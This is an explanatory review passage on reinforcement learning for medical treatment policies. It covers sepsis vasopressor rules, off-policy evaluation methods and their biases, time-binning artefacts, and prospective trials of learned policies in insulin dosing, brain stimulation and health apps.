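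The reward is another concern. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review for intensive care doctors, lists a 20-point penalty for death, one point for each hour survived in intensive care, and small gains for improved measurements. Ignoring the measurements, a patient who recovers enough to leave after 24 hours scores 24, the same as one who dies after 44 hours. The review also notes that the learning method had no penalty for actions missing from the records. Choosing between two actions leaves less room for error than choosing among 25, but a rule that starts vasopressin nearly three times as often as doctors do must often choose the action that is less common in the records.

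Randomized trials avoid confounding by assigning treatment by chance. In the largest vasopressin trial described in *Timing of vasoactive agents and corticosteroid initiation in septic shock*, 35.4 percent of patients who received vasopressin died within 28 days, compared with 39.3 percent on norepinephrine alone, but the difference was not significant. Murray and colleagues cite a pooled risk ratio from trials of 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04, and consider the OVISS benefit larger than expected. But the OVISS odds ratio corresponds to a risk ratio of about 0.9, which falls within that interval. The trials also didn't test the OVISS rule, and the large trial found fewer deaths with vasopressin among patients in less severe shock.

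The results of later observational studies differ. In one by White and colleagues, cited by Zhang and colleagues, starting vasopressin within six hours appeared beneficial. *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* (Rimawi, 2025) describes another, by Sacha and colleagues, of 1,409 patients who received vasopressin. Higher norepinephrine doses and lactate levels at the start of vasopressin predicted death, but the time since the onset of shock did not. An early start may therefore look beneficial partly because patients are less sick when they receive the drug.

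Zhang and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with the rule. Among patients on low vasopressor doses, where OVISS tends to recommend vasopressin, the estimated death rate was 7.3 percentage points higher with vasopressin, though the interval just included zero. Among those on higher doses, it was 4.9 points lower with vasopressin. They warn that their overall vasopressin estimate is fragile too, with an E-value of 1.24. Zhang's and Sacha's groups both used two databases that also supplied patients for OVISS, so the conflicting results are probably due in large part to how each group selected and compared patients.

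Natalie Achamallah, an intensive care doctor interviewed in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, thinks OVISS supports current guidelines but does not consider it evidence that reinforcement learning makes better decisions than clinicians. A May 2026 review, *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, describes starting vasopressin fairly early as reasonable but notes that no randomized trial has confirmed the benefit. The trial described in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* addresses part of the question by assigning 13 hospitals to start vasopressin once patients reach either a low or a high dose of other vasopressors.

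### Language models that propose doses

*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that restricts the choice of treatment in a different way. A small language model, trained to imitate doctors, reads a patient's measurements as labelled text and assigns a probability to each of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. The system then draws eight proposals at random from these probabilities, with repeats allowed.

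A separate set of neural networks, trained on patients' outcomes, then makes two estimates of each proposal's value. The system discards proposals whose two estimates differ widely, unless that would leave none, and picks the remaining proposal with the highest estimated value. Another language model explains the choice afterwards, so the explanation can't influence it.

Drawing proposals from the language model limits the harm from an overvalued dose. If the model gives a dose a 1 percent probability, that dose appears among eight draws only about 8 percent of the time, so the system can't recommend it more often than that, however high its estimated value.

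For 500 Boston patients held out of training, the system's estimated value was 0.214 higher than the doctors' (interval 0.091 to 0.300), on a scale from −1 if every patient dies to 1 if every patient survives. For 571 patients at a Beijing hospital, where the researchers refitted the value estimates, the difference was 0.058 and the interval included zero. Selecting by value also raised the estimates when a conventional numerical model made the proposals, so the gain doesn't depend on using a language model.

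Without the rule about disagreement, the estimated value for the Boston patients was 1.02, higher than it could be even if everyone survived. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates depend heavily on a few patients and that unrecorded clinical factors may distort them. They don't interpret the gain as a reduction in deaths.

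## Estimating a treatment policy's value before anyone uses it

Komorowski and colleagues estimated a value of 84.5 for the AI Clinician's policy, which no doctor had ever followed. They used *off-policy evaluation*, which uses records of decisions made under one policy to estimate how a different policy would perform. Methods for doing this rest on different assumptions and can produce very different estimates for the same policy.

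### Importance sampling

Suppose a hospital tries the two drugs from the earlier example on 80 patients, flipping a coin before every treatment to choose the drug. A researcher wants to use the records to estimate how many patients would recover if everyone received A first, then B if A failed. The results in the table happen to match the true cure rates exactly. A cures 50 percent of the patients who receive it, while B cures 60 percent and kills the rest.

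| Treatment received | Patients | Recovered | Importance weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, which worked | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| A, then B | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| A, then A again | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 40 | 24 | 0 |

Thirty patients received the treatment the policy would have given them, and 26 of them recovered. This 87 percent recovery rate overestimates how well the policy would do, because the 30 include too few patients who needed a second drug. A patient cured by the first dose of A had to match the policy on only one coin flip, while a patient whom A failed had to match it on two.

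*Importance sampling* corrects this by giving each record an importance weight:

w = the product, over all decisions, of (probability that the new policy takes the recorded action ÷ probability that the old policy took it)

The new policy always starts with A, and the coin chose A half the time, so one matching decision gives a weight of 1 ÷ ½ = 2. Two matching decisions give a weight of 4, and any mismatch gives 0. The estimate is (20 × 2 + 6 × 4) / 80 = 0.8, the same value that dynamic programming gave earlier using the true cure rates.

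The method needs no model of how the drugs work, and its errors average out to zero over many repetitions if three conditions hold. The researcher must know the old policy's probabilities. The old policy must sometimes have taken every action that the new one would take. And the records must include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Choosing treatments by coin flip would satisfy all three conditions. Doctors don't choose treatments this way, so researchers have to estimate how likely each treatment was, and small errors in those estimates multiply across decisions. If every estimated probability is 10% below its true value, a record with 13 decisions gets nearly four times its correct weight.

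Unequal weights also make the estimate less precise. The *effective sample size* is roughly the number of equally weighted records that would give the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size in this example is 80² / 240, or about 27 patients. It falls quickly as the number of decisions grows. After 20 decisions, each made by a coin flip between two actions, only about one record in a million matches a policy that fixes every action, and that record has a weight of about a million.

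### Twenty-five patients out of 3,855

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, measured how often doctors' treatment of sepsis matched a learned policy. They learned a policy for fluids and vasopressors from four-fifths of 19,275 patients and evaluated it on the other 3,855, repeating this with 50 random splits. On average, doctors had treated only 25 of the 3,855 exactly as the policy recommended. These patients' records averaged 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for the whole group, because a shorter stay gives doctors fewer chances to depart from the policy. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

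With so few matches, ordinary importance sampling gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. *Weighted importance sampling* prevents this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. Suppose the coin-flip trial had only eight patients. Five start with A, and three of them recover. The other two of those five then get B, and one recovers. The ordinary estimate is (3 × 2 + 1 × 4) / 8 = 1.25, a recovery rate of 125 percent. The weights add up to 3 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 14, so the weighted estimate is 10/14, or 0.71.

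The weighted version is biased when few records match. If only one patient matches, the estimate is that patient's outcome, which in the two-drug example averages 0.87 instead of 0.8. In the sepsis data, a weighted method ranked a policy of never treating patients above the others tested because of a bias towards healthier patients, as already seen with the AI Clinician.

An evaluation can use more of the records if the policy leaves some choice open. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) assumes that doctors follow the recommendation 90 percent of the time and otherwise act as usual, so a single disagreement with the recommendation no longer reduces a record's weight to zero. The result estimates the value of this mixture, which is closer to current practice than the learned policy alone. Gottesman and colleagues suggest that a policy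 that leaves some choice open may be preferable anyway, since a clinician could choose among several recommended treatments.

### Fitted Q-evaluation

*Fitted Q-evaluation* predicts outcomes instead of reweighting them. It works like Q-learning, except that its target uses the actions of the policy under evaluation rather than the best action on record:

target = r + γ × the average of Q(s′, b) over the actions b that the policy would choose

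In the coin-flip trial, six of the ten patients who received A and then B recovered, so B is worth 0.6 at the last decision. Of the 40 patients who started with A, half recovered at once and the other half reached a state worth 0.6. Starting with A is therefore worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8.

This method copes better with long records because it learns from each decision separately. A patient whose doctor departed from the policy on the second day still provides information about the first day. But when there are many possible states, the researcher has to fill gaps in the data with a neural network, which means assuming that similar situations have similar values. If the researcher assumes that B works equally well as a first and a second treatment, the estimate for B can draw on 50 patients instead of ten. But if B cures only 40 percent of the patients whom A failed, the pooled cure rate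 is (24 + 4) / 50 = 0.56, and the policy appears to cure 78 percent of patients when it would cure 70 percent. A larger trial of the same kind would reduce the random error in the estimate but not this bias.

Researchers sometimes skip this step and report the action values the learner computed while choosing its policy. Those values favour actions that did well by luck. In a study of 44,894 Korean stroke patients, *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) found that such estimates were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation.

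Fitted Q-evaluation can fail even when the old policy tried every action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a simulated test in which one set of records came from a policy that randomised its actions but seldom reached the situations that the candidate policies would reach. The method's ranking of the candidates had almost no correlation with the true ranking (−0.04). Importance sampling didn't solve the problem, because its effective sample size dropped to about 1.5 of the 500 records. Records from several policies helped both methods, and raised importance sampling's effective sample size to about 57 for the candidates that resembled those policies.

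### Combining the two

*Doubly robust* estimation starts from the fitted values and uses importance weights to correct their errors. Suppose the fitted value of "A, then B" is 0.7, and the fitted value of B after A fails is correct at 0.6. Of the 40 patients who started with A, 20 recovered, which is 0.3 better than the predicted 0.7. The other 20 reached a state worth 0.6, which is 0.1 worse than predicted. With a weight of 2, the errors add up to 2 × (20 × 0.3 − 20 × 0.1) = 8, or 0.1 for each of the 80 patients. The patients who then received B did exactly as well as predicted, so they add no further correction, and the corrected estimate is 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8.

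With enough records, the estimate is right if either the fitted values or the weights are right. However, a missing measure of severity can make both wrong, and the weights limit how precise the correction can be. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) notes that the method's performance still depends on the effective sample size.

In the tests by Gottesman and colleagues, the learned policy looked better than the doctors' under a weighted doubly robust estimate, but not under weighted importance sampling, which uses no model. The model probably caused the apparent advantage. Its estimate of the learned policy's value was about 70, while the doctors' policy was worth about 30. Because the rewards were discounted, saving every patient would have been worth only about 50 at the usual length of stay. A value of 70 meant that nobody would die and that patients would also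 leave in about half the usual time.

### Errors that no choice of estimator can fix

Hospital records contain too little data to evaluate some treatments in some patient states. ICU-Sepsis, a widely used simulator built from the records of a Boston hospital, has 713 patient states and 25 treatments. Of the 17,825 combinations, doctors chose only 2,238, about one in eight, more than 20 times. For the rest, the simulator by default assumes that a rare treatment works like the average of the common ones in that state, but another setting assumes that it kills the patient. Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, calculated how much the choice between these assumptions matters.

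| Policy | Survival if rare treatments kill | Survival if they match the common ones | Highest survival consistent with the simulator's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy using only common treatments | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| One learned with batch-constrained Q-learning | 70.5% | 80.2% | 83.8% |
| Doctors | 41.6% | 78.2% | 89.2% |
| Random treatment | 0.8% | 78.0% | 99.7% |

With the default setting, choosing treatments at random looks about as good as following the doctors. The doctors' range is wide only because the simulator discards what happened to patients after rare treatments, which the hospital's records do show. Alif and colleagues propose reporting an interval for each policy and calling one policy better than another only when its lowest value exceeds the other's highest. Without any assumption about rare treatments, this rule identified a better policy in only 6.6 percent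 of the comparisons that involved them.

They also tested a version of this rule that assumes rare treatments are no better than common ones. In a sepsis simulator whose dynamics they knew exactly, the rule made 152,237 comparisons without an error. When they estimated the effects of common treatments from records, about one comparison in ten was wrong, so the intervals also need to allow for sampling error.

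Discarding detail about patients can also make a policy's value impossible to determine, even in a randomised trial. Suppose half of patients are severely ill, a coin flip decides who gets a drug, and 60 percent recover with or without it. A proposed policy gives the drug only to the severely ill. If the drug raises their recovery rate from 50 to 70 percent and lowers that of mild cases from 70 to 50, then 70 percent of patients recover under the policy. If the two groups' rates are swapped, only 50 percent do. Records that omit severity look the same in both cases. Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove for a single decision that researchers can safely merge two kinds of patient only if each action has the same importance weight for both. Otherwise, collecting more records cannot resolve the ambiguity.

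Missing outcomes are another source of bias. Suppose 50 patients get better and 50 get worse, and 40 of those who improved return a questionnaire but only 20 of the others do. Judging by the replies, the treatment appears to help two-thirds of patients instead of half. Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, explain that this biases both importance sampling and fitted Q-evaluation. They estimate the missing outcomes from what happened to the patients next, such as later laboratory results. This works only if those results reflect the outcome and are otherwise unrelated to whether the patient replied.

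The reward can also mislead. Rhee used fitted Q-evaluation for the stroke patients because the effective sample size for importance sampling was only about 94. The reward was mainly a score for disability after three months, with a penalty for getting worse in the first days. A learned policy for choosing drugs that prevent clots appeared to beat the doctors by 0.0101, with a p-value of 0.0002. When Rhee subtracted the part of each patient's reward that a model could predict from their condition on admission, the gain shrank to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant.

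Subtracting the same amount whichever drug a patient receives can't change which policy is truly better, so most of a real gain should have remained. Rhee estimates that the correction would remove at most about 27 percent of a true treatment effect, but the gain shrank by 75 percent. Most of the original gain therefore probably reflected how ill the patients were at the start, though a small benefit remains possible. The original gain had also passed a check for unrecorded confounders, with an E-value of 18.37, compared with 1.46 for OVISS, but Rhee calculated the 18.37 from the ratio of the gain to its statistical uncertainty, so it partly measures precision rather than the size of the effect.

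Researchers can look for confounding by checking *covariate balance*. If the weights are right, groups of patients who received different treatments should have similar recorded characteristics after weighting. Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, applied this check to sepsis data prepared as in the AI Clinician study. With 25 possible treatments, the variances of the compared groups had diverged by the fourth decision. They concluded that either such studies are at high risk of bias or the check is too noisy for long treatment sequences, and that in either case nobody can call the existing studies statistically robust.

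### Time steps that reverse cause and effect

All these methods assume that the order of events in the records is correct. Staff measure and treat patients at irregular times, but most studies divide the records into fixed intervals and average the data in each, a step called *binning*. If a study pairs measurements and treatments from the same interval, some measurements may come after the treatment and reflect its effects. The recommended remedy is to pair each treatment with the measurements from the previous interval.

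Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) showed in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* that grouping patient records into fixed time intervals can reverse the apparent order of cause and effect. Suppose a patient's blood glucose is high at 10:10 and a nurse increases the insulin at 10:24. With two-hour intervals, the record pairs the increase with the average glucose between 8:00 and 10:00, which may have been normal. The high reading appears only in the next observation, as if it had followed the extra insulin, so an algorithm could learn that insulin raises glucose.

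They looked for such cases in the records of 12,238 intensive care patients receiving continuous insulin. They found 39,342 high glucose readings followed by an increase in insulin, typically after 14 minutes, and 2,049 low readings followed by a reduction or a stop, typically after eight minutes. Binning reversed the apparent order whenever both events fell in the same interval, which happened in more than 70 percent of these pairs. That is about the share one would expect, since an event and a response 14 minutes later fall within the same clock hour 77 percent of the time. The share rose with longer intervals. Averaging also hid many dangerously high or low readings and merged separate dose changes into one.

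Frost and colleagues used virtual patients to test whether this harms the learned policies. The patients came from a simulator of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal studies before human trials. There were 30, divided equally among adults, adolescents and children. The researchers used 18 for training, six for tuning and six for the final test. They changed the simulator so that the time between decisions varied randomly from ten minutes to two hours.

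A program trained by reinforcement learning inside the simulator stood in for a competent clinician. The researchers chose a version of the program that scored 70 to 80 percent as well as its best, to leave room for improvement. They prepared four versions of the records of its decisions: one with the original timing, one that treated every ten minutes as a new decision, and two that grouped the data into two-hour and four-hour intervals. They then trained three offline methods on each version, 50 times each. One method imitated the clinician program, and the others were conservative Q-learning and a related method, implicit Q-learning.

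Both Q-learning methods clearly outperformed the clinician program when they learned from the original timing. With ten-minute steps, only implicit Q-learning did better, and only modestly. With two-hour intervals, no method outperformed the clinician program. With four-hour intervals, which are common in sepsis research, all three methods did worse than the clinician program, and performance was up to 60 percent lower than with the original timing.

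Fitted Q-evaluation failed to detect this. Its estimates were fairly accurate for the original and ten-minute records, but for binned records it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the policies achieved. The evaluation used the same distorted records as the training, so it again assigned high values to actions that looked good only because of the distortion.

These figures come from a simulation and may not hold in hospitals. The virtual patients are simpler than real ones, and Frost and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the results more sensitive to binning. The times between decisions were random, whereas hospital staff check a deteriorating patient more often. The study also didn't test model-based methods such as the AI Clinician's. The reversed order of events does occur in real insulin records, but the study doesn't show how much worse it makes policies for real patients,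 or for sepsis.

Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the original timing. The learner can allow for unequal gaps by basing the discount on elapsed time, so a value five ten-minute steps ahead is multiplied by γ⁵ rather than γ.

Shorter intervals are a simpler alternative, but they make importance sampling harder. If a policy independently agrees with the doctors 90 percent of the time at each step, it matches every decision in about 12 percent of 80-hour records divided into four-hour steps. With one-hour steps, it does so in about one in 4,600. Sun and Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours using 18,377 intensive care stays by sepsis patients. During tuning, the effective sample size on test records reached more than 350 with eight-hour steps but only about 80 with one-hour steps.

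They also found that estimated survival was close to 100 percent when the effective sample size was small and fell as the sample size grew. Choosing the policy with the highest estimate would therefore tend to select the least reliable one, so they set a minimum effective sample size. One policy still scored 96.9 percent in the final test on an effective sample of 2.2 patients, compared with 94.1 percent for the doctors.

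Policies learned with one- or two-hour steps were the most stable overall, but few were clearly better than the doctors. The two-hour policy, tested on two-hour records, scored 95.2 percent (interval 92.6 to 97.1). Sun and Tang had to use binned records for the evaluation too, so their results can't rule out the kind of hidden failure that Frost and colleagues found.

### What a retrospective evaluation should report

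*Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) suggests that readers ask whether the system had all the information that influenced the doctors' decisions, how many patients the evaluation effectively used, and whether the policy would behave as intended in practice. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) adds that studies should report several estimators, uncertainty intervals and simple clinical baselines.

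Some studies already use several estimators. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) reports results from weighted importance sampling, fitted Q-evaluation, a weighted doubly robust estimator and simulation in a learned model. *EHR-MPC* (2026), a study of sepsis treatment, argues that agreement between importance sampling and a learned simulator is stronger evidence than either alone. This is reasonable for errors specific to one method, but Zhao warns that estimators also share assumptions. If the records omit severity, for example, every method can give the same wrong answer.

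The baselines should include policies that are obviously bad. Several studies had supported their policies with graphs showing that patients died least often when their doses were close to the recommended ones. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same graph for a policy of random doses and for one of never treating. Both curves resembled the learned policy's, and for vasopressors the three were indistinguishable. Most of the recommended doses were small, so the patients whose doses were far from any of these policies were mostly very sick patients who had received large doses.

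Researchers should also report how much the policy changes when they make different but equally reasonable choices. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups and learned a policy, then repeated the process with different random starting points for the sorting. The new policies matched the first on only 26 percent of treatment choices. Similar tests can vary the reward, the discount factor and the length of the time steps. For treatments that doctors rarely gave, researchers should report a range, as Alif and colleagues did, instead of a single figure. They should also state how they handled the timing of measurements and treatments.

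This kind of evidence is better for refining current practice than for discovering a new treatment, because the effective sample size is largest for policies close to what doctors already do. It also can't show whether doctors would follow the recommendations, or how well a policy would perform once its own decisions began to change the patient conditions it has to handle. Of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 45 relied on retrospective evaluation alone, two used a simulator, and three tested policies in prospective trials with people.

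## Testing and training learned policies on patients

Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 offline studies published between 2016 and 2026. Only three tested a policy prospectively on people. One adjusted insulin for hospital patients with diabetes, one controlled electrical stimulation of the brain in Parkinson's disease, and one planned exercises for men with incontinence after prostate surgery. The three studies included 36 treated patients in total, and none had a separate control group.

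A trial can keep the policy fixed, as a drug trial keeps the drug fixed, and estimate its effect on patients. Alternatively, it can let the policy keep learning during the trial. Later patients then receive care under a different policy from earlier ones, so the trial tests the learning method rather than a single treatment rule. A learning policy also has to explore by trying different treatments on patients.

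### Trials of fixed policies

The insulin system, RL-DITR, learned from the records of 12,981 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. One part of it predicts how a patient's blood glucose will respond to each dose, and the policy learns by trying doses against these predictions (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*). Training also moves the policy towards the doses that doctors gave, to keep its own doses within a safe range.

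Wang and colleagues tested their insulin-dosing system in three stages. They first compared it with 15 doctors on the records of 40 patients, measuring how far each dose was from one chosen by an expert panel. The average difference was 1.18 units for the system, 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for intermediate ones and 0.95 for senior ones. Next, specialists judged its recommendations for 20 current patients. Finally, 16 patients received insulin on its advice for five days, though doctors could reject any dose. Their mean glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre, and the share of time in the target range rose from 61.4 to 85.5 percent. No patient had a severe episode of low blood sugar. But these patients were in hospital to get their glucose under control, and without a control group nobody can tell how much they would have improved under ordinary care.

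A later trial at three Shanghai hospitals did have a control group. Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, randomly assigned 149 patients with type 2 diabetes to receive insulin doses recommended by an AI system or chosen by senior specialists. Several of the researchers had also worked on RL-DITR, but this system doesn't use reinforcement learning. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control*, used XGBoost, a supervised method that combines many decision trees, to train it on 38,406 insulin doses from 3,275 patients.

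Over five days, patients in the AI group spent 76.4 percent of the time in the target range, compared with 73.6 percent in the specialists' group. The estimated difference was 2.7 percentage points, with an interval from −2.7 to 8.0. This interval excluded a result more than 6 points worse, which was the standard the researchers had set in advance for calling the system "noninferior". The trial supports using computer advice for routine insulin adjustment under a doctor's supervision, at least for a few days. It doesn't show that the system is better than specialists, or that reinforcement learning would add anything.

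*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomized trials, warns that the label "AI-assisted" covers many different computational methods. *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses* reports a trial in which 84 adults with type 1 diabetes used either a system that updated its dosing advice weekly or a calculator that didn't adapt. After 12 weeks, the system had lowered HbA1c, a measure of average blood glucose, by 0.40 percentage points more than the calculator.

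Standard brain stimulators for Parkinson's disease deliver pulses of constant strength, which drains the battery and can cause side effects such as impaired speech. In *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment*, Gao, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained policies to vary the strength in response to brain signals and tested them on patients. Each policy stayed fixed during a clinic visit, but between monthly visits the researchers retrained their policies on all the data so far and used off-policy evaluation to choose which to try next. Some of the early data came from a controller that picked strengths at random within set limits.

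The learned policies used 20 to 55 percent less stimulation energy in the four patients. Most comparisons of tremor, hand movement and patients' ratings showed no significant difference from constant stimulation, but a trial with four patients and sessions of 5 to 20 minutes could easily miss a real difference. Gao and colleagues could also compare predicted returns with those they later measured, a check that the sepsis studies lack. Their model of the patient ranked policies better than importance sampling did.

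In the incontinence trial, 16 men followed a program's advice on exercise, drinking and urination for three months. Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence* that the median number of leaks fell from seven a day to four. Since this kind of incontinence usually lasts 3 to 12 months, some of the men would probably have improved without the program. They also write that the program learned its values offline, without exploring in patients, but that it sometimes tried an action other than the one with the highest value. This is puzzling because trying such actions is exploration, even if the program never updated its values with the results.

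### The AI Clinician at the bedside

The AI Clinician, the sepsis system that recommends fluids and vasopressors, has moved slowly towards use in hospitals. As part of assessing the system's safety, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four clinical hazards in sepsis treatment in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. The system's first hospital study, XP1, received a favourable ethics opinion in January 2022, according to the Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1*. XP1 used *shadow mode*, in which the system makes recommendations for real patients but the doctors treating them don't see the advice. Shadow mode can expose software faults and alarming doses without endangering anyone, but it can't show whether the advice helps patients, because their doctors don't act on it.

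The next study, XP2, would run the system in real time at the bedside in four intensive care units. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* lists 64 planned participants, counting both doctors and patients, and gives the study's status as "not yet enrolling". The study is meant to test whether the system works in a busy ward, before a large randomized trial that would measure patients' outcomes. AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2*, a copy of the registry made in June 2026, gives the status as unknown. The entry had not changed since February 2023, although the study was due to finish in June 2023. The registry therefore doesn't show whether XP2 ever began, and eight years after the original paper it contains no evidence that the policy saves lives.

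### Trials that randomise more than once

An ordinary randomized trial assigns each patient to a treatment only once, which isn't enough to find a good sequence of treatments. In the earlier two-drug example, drug B would look better in a trial that compared single doses, even though starting with A is the better policy.

A *sequential multiple assignment randomized trial*, or SMART, randomises patients again at later decisions. The hospital that flipped a coin before every treatment was running a simple SMART, so its records suited importance sampling.

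The disadvantage of a SMART is that it needs many patients. Only ten of that hospital's 80 patients received B after A had failed, so observing 100 such patients would require enrolling about 800. A SMART can therefore compare a handful of treatment sequences, but not the 25 possible doses that the AI Clinician chooses from every four hours.

A *micro-randomized trial* suits treatments that are brief, mild and frequent, such as messages from a phone app. The app decides at random whether to send a message, sometimes hundreds of times for the same person, and researchers compare what happens shortly after a message with what happens when the app sends none. The outcome must be one that can be measured repeatedly, such as steps walked in the next half hour, so the design can't be used for survival, which is observed only once per person.

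### Thompson sampling

In a basic micro-randomized trial, the probability of choosing each action stays the same throughout. *Thompson sampling* instead keeps updating it to match the probability that the action is best, given the data so far.

Suppose an app has sent two kinds of message ten times each. The first led to a walk six times and the second four times. If every success rate was equally plausible at the start, the probability that the first message is better is now 0.80, so the app sends it next time with probability 0.80. To do this, the app randomly draws a plausible success rate for each message and sends the message with the higher rate. It explores less as the evidence becomes clearer. If it had sent each message 100 times, with 60 and 40 successes, it would send the first message more than 99 percent of the time.

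Many health apps use a *contextual bandit*, a version of reinforcement learning that takes the person's circumstances into account but treats each decision separately. It has far less to learn than a full reinforcement learner, but it ignores delayed effects. For example, people who receive too many reminders stop reading them.

HeartSteps, an app that encourages walking, deals with this by requiring a larger expected benefit before it sends a suggestion to someone who has recently had many. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) describes a second safeguard, which keeps the probability of sending a suggestion between 0.1 and 0.8, however strongly the program's estimates favor one choice. This lets the program keep learning if people's responses change. It also keeps the records useful for evaluating other policies, because an action chosen with probability 0.1 has an importance weight of at most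 10 for that decision, whereas one chosen with probability 0.001 could have a weight of 1,000. As a result, the app sometimes sends a suggestion even when it estimates that sending none would be better.

HeartSteps cannot always choose at random whether to send a suggestion. *Did we personalize?* (2023), which analyses a trial of the app with 91 users who had mildly raised blood pressure, explains that the program never sends one when sending nothing is the only ethical or feasible choice. A user who is driving would be an obvious example. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) adds that the users, technology and messages changed across the app's four deployments, so what one version learned may not hold for the next.

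### A learner in a dental trial

Oralytics is an app that works with a sensor-equipped toothbrush to improve brushing in people at risk of dental disease. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of the app that ran from September 2023 to July 2024 and enrolled 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles, each for 70 days. Twice a day, before the participant's usual brushing time, the program decided whether to send an encouraging prompt.

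1. Every morning, the program collected the latest data from each participant's toothbrush and app.
2. It summarised the participant's situation using the time of day, the quality of brushing and number of prompts over the past week, and whether the participant had opened the app the day before.
3. It estimated how much a prompt would help in that situation and turned the estimate, with its uncertainty, into a probability of sending one. Where standard Thompson sampling asks only whether a prompt would help, Oralytics used a smooth curve that also reflected how much.
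4. It drew the decision at random using that probability. It also drew provisional decisions for the following weeks, and the phone downloaded the whole schedule when the participant next opened the app.
5. Every Sunday, it updated its estimates using the results from all participants.

The reward was the quality of the brushing that followed, adjusted for the estimated effect of a prompt on later brushing. The program learned one model for everybody, because 140 decisions per person are too few to learn separate models from such noisy data. In simulations based on the trial, good brushing averaged 69.7 seconds with the shared model and 69.4 with separate models. This advantage is tiny, and there was no clear difference for the quarter of participants who brushed worst, though Trella and colleagues consider the shared model worthwhile.

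The trial's rules forbade improvised repairs because changing the program midway would make it hard to say what the participants had received. The team therefore decided in advance what the software should do when something broke, and all three fallbacks were needed.

| Problem | Fallback | Use during the trial |
|---|---|---|
| The phone can't get a new schedule | Follow the last one it downloaded | Two outages of two days each, affecting 23 and 24 people |
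| The program can't build a schedule | Send each prompt with probability 0.5 | Three times, affecting one, one and five people |
| Data are missing or malformed | Store them but don't learn from them | Eight days, one person each day |

*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) explains how the team kept the trial reproducible. Oralytics kept its probabilities within a range fixed in advance and recorded every situation, decision, reward and probability, along with the random seeds and code versions. MiWaves, a trial of an app to reduce cannabis use, used a different fallback and kept the previous policy when an update failed, according to *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024). Fallbacks don't catch every error. In Oralytics, for example, an engineering fault saved seven participants'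 data incorrectly, so the researchers had to leave them out of the analysis.

The program's estimates could have drifted by chance, so to test whether it had learned anything, Trella and colleagues compared them with estimates from 500 simulated reruns of the trial in which prompts had no effect in the situation of interest. For people who had brushed poorly, received few prompts and not opened the app the day before, the program had learned that an evening prompt helps, and the simulated trials seldom produced such a strong trend. It had also learned not to prompt people in the morning if they already brushed well, had received more prompts and had used the app. It seemed to have learned that morning prompts help poor brushers who had already received many, but that trend was no stronger than chance would produce. This is evidence that the program can detect when a prompt works, but the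 simulations don't test whether the app improves dental health.

### Who bears the cost of exploring

Frost and colleagues write that letting a program try potentially harmful treatments on patients outside a formal trial would expose them to unjustifiable risks. Trials also put patients at risk, so the question is when that risk is acceptable.

In the coin-flip trial of the two drugs, 55 of the 80 patients recovered. Whether they were better off in the trial depends on how the hospital's doctors had been treating patients until then. If the doctors had been giving everyone drug B, the stronger single dose, only 48 would have recovered, so the participants did better in the trial. If the doctors had already been giving A and then B, the best policy, 64 would have recovered. The trial would then have confirmed what they were doing, but with nine fewer recoveries. Before the trial, nobody knows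 whether participants will do better or worse than under the usual treatment.

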